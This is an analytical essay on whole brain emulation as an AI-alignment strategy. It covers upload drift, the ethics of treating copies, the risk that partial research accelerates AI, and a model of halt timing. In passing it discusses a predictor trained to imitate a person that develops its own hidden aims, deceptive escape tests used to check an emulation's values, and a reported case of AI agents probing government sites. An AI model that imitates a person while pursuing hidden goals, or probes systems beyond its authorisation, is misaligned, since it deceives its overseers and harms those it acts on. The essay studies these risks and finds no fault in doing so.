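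The 2025 post also proposes a way to copy a person without a scan. Developers would train a neural network to predict the person's actions, using recordings from the person's brain to make the task easier. As training progressed, they would use recordings made longer before each action, so that the network had to work out what the person would choose instead of detecting a choice already made.

The main objection is that predicting a person is harder than being one, because the predictor has to estimate the probability of everything the person might do. Training might therefore produce something smarter than the person that imitates them well but has its own aims. The author accepts this argument, but hopes that enough brain data would make prediction so easy that simulating the person becomes the simplest solution. Nobody has shown this, so for now the result would count as an imitation.

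### Isolation, speed and self-improvement

Even a perfect copy would immediately begin a very different life from the original's. At 10,000 times human speed, a one-minute remark from a living colleague would seem to last nearly a week, so the uploads would have only each other for company. Ten subjective years would pass in under nine hours. At five times human speed, the remark would seem to last five minutes, and ten subjective years would take two calendar years. The slow speeds that current chips allow would reduce the uploads' output, but would give people outside much more time to notice changes in them.

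One commenter on the 2025 post expected a fast copy to diverge quickly, because the commenter's own values had changed over the past ten years. The author replied that people usually endorse changes in their values. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, because people judge the change by the values they ended up with. The author had conceded in the post that an emulation would drift unless it kept studying its original, and that strong sufficiency would probably decay over time.

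Drift isn't always bad. A researcher who thought about ethics for decades and never changed their mind would be rather worrying. But it is hard to tell growth from damage, and nobody could ask the original researcher, because the scan kills them. An organisation could keep a paused copy of the emulation from its first day and occasionally wake it to judge its successors, though this would work only while the early copy could still understand them.

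Deliberate self-improvement, which MIRI's leaders hope for, would be riskier. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that after millions of subjective years with superhuman abilities, even the nicest person could destroy humanity by accident, for instance through a physics experiment. Another replied that such a capable mind would also be much better at avoiding mistakes, and that people could upgrade several uploads together, slowly, so that none dominated.

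Upgrading uploads slowly and carefully depends on nobody else hurrying. A commenter on the 2025 post imagined a rival that built minds able to hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for people, and didn't care whether the result was still human. An organisation that kept its uploads human would probably fall behind such a rival. The author suggested that regulators could ban reckless modifications, so this form of the proposal also relies on governments to restrain competitors.

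### Consent and the treatment of copies

Making an emulation safe could also mean mistreating it. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that builds an emulation called Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her thoughts are incoherent. Engineers adjust her over the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, then test her values by tricking her into believing she has escaped. Whenever she chooses badly, they erase her memory, alter her and try again.

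Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes, watches, exploits, confines and stunts her, and it gives her no say in the rules she lives under. Bradley and Saad argue that many of these wrongs are also standard safety measures. They don't predict that every emulation would go through all of this, or claim that ethical treatment is impossible.

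They doubt that Emma's consent could justify her treatment. She can't agree to the process that creates her, because she doesn't exist yet. Later, she can't give informed consent while the company is deceiving her. Her mind also keeps changing, so agreeing at one stage doesn't guarantee that she would agree at the next.

An alignment researcher would be better placed than Emma, because an adult can consent before the scan. The researcher could agree to die, to be copied and to face deceptive tests afterwards, as people in drug trials agree that they may receive a placebo. Consent would be easiest to accept from someone who was already dying. But no human emulation has been run, so nobody could tell the volunteer what it would be like.

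The volunteer would also be consenting for the copies, each of which would remember agreeing and might regret it. For the consent to mean much, a copy must be able to withdraw. If one did, the organisation would have to pay about $40,000 an hour to keep running a researcher who had stopped working, pause them indefinitely, or delete them. Bradley and Saad think that deleting a person is usually a serious wrong. They also reject self-defence as an excuse for destroying a dangerous emulation if the company knew about the danger when it made the emulation. Saving backups doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because it creates more minds that somebody may later delete.

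Running costs would also encourage bad treatment of uploads. At the memo's central price, eight hours of sleep at human speed would cost $320,000. Emma's makers avoid this expense by resetting her to an earlier, rested state. Resetting an alignment researcher would erase the day's work, so the project has at least one practical reason to let its uploads sleep.

An emulation might not be conscious. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to put the chance that it would be at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put the chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's below 1%. One stage of Emma's testing lasts about ten million subjective years, so even a 1% chance gives it the same expected weight as 100,000 years of that treatment for a human. Fifty uploads running for a year at five times human speed would live through only 250 subjective years. But supporters of uploading can't easily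 dismiss the problem by doubting that copies are conscious, because they trust the copies on the grounds that they work in the same way as the original person.

Another commenter on the 2025 post worried that once the technology spread, people could run emulations on private servers and do anything they liked to them without anyone finding out. The commenter didn't expect governments to protect these emulations reliably, because the emulations couldn't rise up against a government that ignored them. The author replied that people would put an enormous amount of thought into such problems once uploading looked practical. That may be true, but the alignment proposal calls for producing uploads quickly, which could leave less time for that thought.

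### The argument that partial success is harmful

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) accepts that a true human emulation would be very valuable, and perhaps enough to end the danger from AI. Its objection is to the results that researchers would produce on the way:

1. Human intelligence depends on many parts of the brain, including types of cell, circuits and learning rules, and some are much harder to reproduce than others.
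2. Researchers will therefore have working models of some parts long before they can emulate a whole person.
3. AI developers can use those parts in systems that are neither complete nor human.
4. Developers are better at finding such uses than emulation researchers are at keeping their results secret.
5. A project that makes real progress will probably stall before it finishes, having sped up dangerous AI without producing an upload.

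An accurate model of how a single neuron changes over many days might count as a partial emulation, and so might the tools for making one. According to the post, solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad. A project with a 5% chance of finishing would be worth attempting only if success did more than 19 times as much good as failure did harm.

The 2026 argument extends Bostrom's worry about a spillover into neuromorphic AI to cover the spread of data, methods and even the knowledge that something is possible. A rival who knows that a method works will search for it with more confidence.

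Researchers might try to avoid the danger by working in secret until they had emulated a whole person, but the post's author doubts that such a large, long project could avoid leaks. Researchers could also try to copy a brain without understanding any of it, but they would still need to test their methods on small pieces, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy part of one. Leaving out the learning rules would withhold the most dangerous part, but the resulting frozen emulation couldn't do sustained research.

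Part of the author's evidence that AI developers would use partial results is Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million. One of its neuroscientists has said that it wants to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. This shows demand for the by-products, but it also weakens the argument somewhat, because an emulation project adds less danger if Flourish is going to find the algorithm anyway. The author acknowledges that it might be worth racing to finish an emulation in a similar case, where a company had already worked out the dangerous algorithms but hadn't yet built a powerful AI from them.

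The third step has the least evidence behind it. Few useful ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI in recent years. The post's author agrees, but attributes this to how little neuroscientists have worked out so far. That is a fair reply, though it means the lack of past harm can't count against the argument. Developers have also built very capable AI without knowing how synapses learn, so a brain's learning rule would have to improve on the methods they already have.

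### The case for mapping the brain anyway

Connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, may be an exception. Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that it would help with the risk from AI. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defended that view, while agreeing that a project aimed at whole-brain emulation would probably do harm.

The commenter argues that the cortex runs a large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, which would be dangerous if AI developers understood it. Other brain regions produce innate drives, such as loneliness and compassion, through a few thousand distinctive groups of neurons. Developers don't need those drives to build powerful AI, so they have little reason to study them. Safety researchers have more reason to do so, because the drives might show how to build an AI that cares about people.

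Neuroscientists characterise about ten of these groups a year, so if there are 3,000, the work would take 300 years. A connectome wouldn't reveal what each group does, but it could help researchers choose which to study first. The commenter thinks a complete map would add little to the danger from the cortex, because researchers can already examine its repeating circuits in small samples, and thousands of studies have done so.

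The post's author wasn't sure that connectomics was dangerous, but distrusted the reasoning. People have often said that a little progress towards powerful AI was acceptable in exchange for a lot of progress on safety, and the results have been bad. The author also suspected that work on drives is safe partly because it avoids the hardest question, which is how an intelligent mind keeps its values while revising its own thinking. The commenter replied that nobody solves that problem for the next generation of humans before handing them the world.

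Much of this disagreement is about whether to delay AI for as long as possible or prepare for its arrival. People who want delay have little reason to accept any risk from brain research, while those who think delay will fail may accept a small risk in return for useful knowledge. Either way, Byrnes and the commenter expect the benefit to be a better-designed AI, not an upload. That benefit is a good reason to fund wiring maps and the software that traces them, but it doesn't strengthen the case for copying a researcher.

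### An estimate of one day

An appendix to the 2026 memo, mostly written by an AI model, tries to put a number on the by-products. It lists 20 major innovations in machine learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on two of them and a weak one on five. From this and from research spending, it estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress. It then takes $100 million as 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience:

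0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

On this estimate, spending $100 million on emulation research would make powerful AI arrive about a day sooner. The low estimate is 0.2 days and the high estimate is 4 days.

The estimate is reassuring about small grants, but it assumes that emulation research would help AI only as much as average neuroscience does. The critic claims that successful emulation research would help much more. Suppose $100 million had a 1% chance of revealing a learning rule that brought powerful AI forward by five years. The expected speed-up would be 18 days, even though 99 times out of 100 there would be none. The estimate is also of little use for judging a project on davidad's scale, which would cost 5,000 times as much.

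### Why timing depends on a halt

The memo estimates that emulation will arrive a year after human-level AI. Other AI systems would keep improving during that year unless somebody stopped them, so the uploads would start work too late. The memo therefore argues that uploads could matter only during a global halt to AI development long enough to build and use them.

The memo contains a simple model of what early funding would add. Once the halt begins, it has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, so the probability that it survives for *t* months is e^(−*ht*). Building an emulation takes *T* months, or *T* − Δ if earlier research has saved Δ months. The benefit is the extra chance that the emulation is ready before the halt collapses:

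e^(−*h*(*T* − Δ)) − e^(−*hT*) ≈ *h*Δe^(−*hT*)

The approximation works when *h*Δ is small. If *h* is close to zero, the halt will last anyway and the saved time hardly matters. If *h* is large, the halt will probably collapse before the emulation is ready in either case. To find the most favourable value in between, set the derivative with respect to *h* to zero:

Δe^(−*hT*)(1 − *hT*) = 0

This gives *h* = 1/*T*, so saved time is worth most when the expected length of the halt equals the building time. The maximum gain is Δ/(e*T*). With a building time of 12 months and a saving of 0.3 months, it is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9%. Real halts are unlikely to have exactly this value of *h*, so the memo uses 0.3% instead.

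The 0.3-month saving is the share credited to a $100 million investment. If human-level AI is ten years away, the investment is 15% of the field's spending, so it is credited with 15% of the two months that the whole field is expected to save. If human-level AI is five years away, the investment is about 30% of the spending, but the whole field is expected to save only one month, so the investment is still credited with 0.3 months.

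The author then multiplies the 0.3% by two more guesses: a 1% chance that uploads are useful and the world coordinates on a halt, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe from having uploads in time in such a world. By this estimate, $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by three in a million.

### If early research saved a year

Much of that conclusion depends on Δ being tiny. If research saved all 12 months, an emulation would be ready on the first day of the halt. At *h* = 1/12, the gain would be 63%, which is the full probability that the halt would otherwise have collapsed before the emulation was ready. The approximation fails for savings this large, so the 12-month figures in the table come from the exact formula.

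The model also treats the job as finished when the emulation starts running, but the uploads still have to do their research. If the research takes two more years, the halt has to last 36 months instead of 12. The table therefore counts the time until the research is finished.

| Months the halt must last without early research | Largest gain from saving 0.3 months | Largest gain from saving 12 months |
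|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 36 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 180 | 0.06% | 2.5% |

The last row uses davidad's estimate of 15 years for a project with only limited help from AI. Saving a year matters less in that case, because the halt would probably collapse during the other 14.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows 3 to 12 months for working out the rules for how neurons behave and learn, 2 to 4 months for testing the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months for the human scan. Its author thinks nobody can usefully do the first step in advance because it needs AI close to human level. If that is wrong, finishing this step early could save up to a year.

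The memo isn't entirely consistent about the other steps. In its timetable, the mouse tests start only after the first results on neurons, but in its funding model, mouse scanning runs alongside that work and causes no delay. If the steps happen one after the other, a well-tested method for scanning mice could save a month or two by itself, several times the 0.3 months in the model.

A saving of a year is four times what the memo predicts from the entire field over 20 years. A saving that large is more plausible for a project that relies on a limited predictor instead of a superintelligence.

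### How likely a halt looked in late 2026

A useful halt would have to bind every leading developer, in China as well as the United States, for at least a year. Nothing like it existed in early October 2026, although the heads of AI companies had begun to call for a slower pace. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

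OpenAI went further and temporarily paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A pause like this shows that a company can stop training, but it doesn't bind competitors and has no minimum length.

Governments were further from a halt. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, but it covers internal controls and outside auditors, not a halt. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes a new channel for discussing AI incidents, which might eventually help the two countries negotiate a treaty.

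A serious accident could change this quickly, so the memo's 1% chance of a halt may be somewhat low. But raising it to 3% would only triple the benefit of spending $100 million, from three in a million to nine in a million. The length of the halt also matters, and the companies' pauses so far suggest it would more likely last weeks or months than years.

A halt would also have to exempt emulation research so that alignment researchers could be uploaded, but developers could use the exemption as a loophole. Bradley and Saad imagine a scenario in which governments ban AI more advanced than a particular model after a series of disasters, and companies turn to emulation because the ban doesn't cover it.

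By-products could then shorten the halt. If emulation research revealed a more efficient way to learn, developers could build forbidden systems with fewer chips, and inspectors would find them harder to detect. Early research would raise *h*, the monthly chance of collapse, while it reduced *T*, and the two effects would cancel if *h* rose by a factor of *T*/(*T* − Δ). A 2.6% increase in *h* would cancel a saving of 0.3 months out of 12, and a 50% increase would cancel a saving of 12 months out of 36. Faster imaging and tracing seem unlikely to raise *h* much. Work on learning rules is more likely to raise it, but is also the early research that could save the most time.
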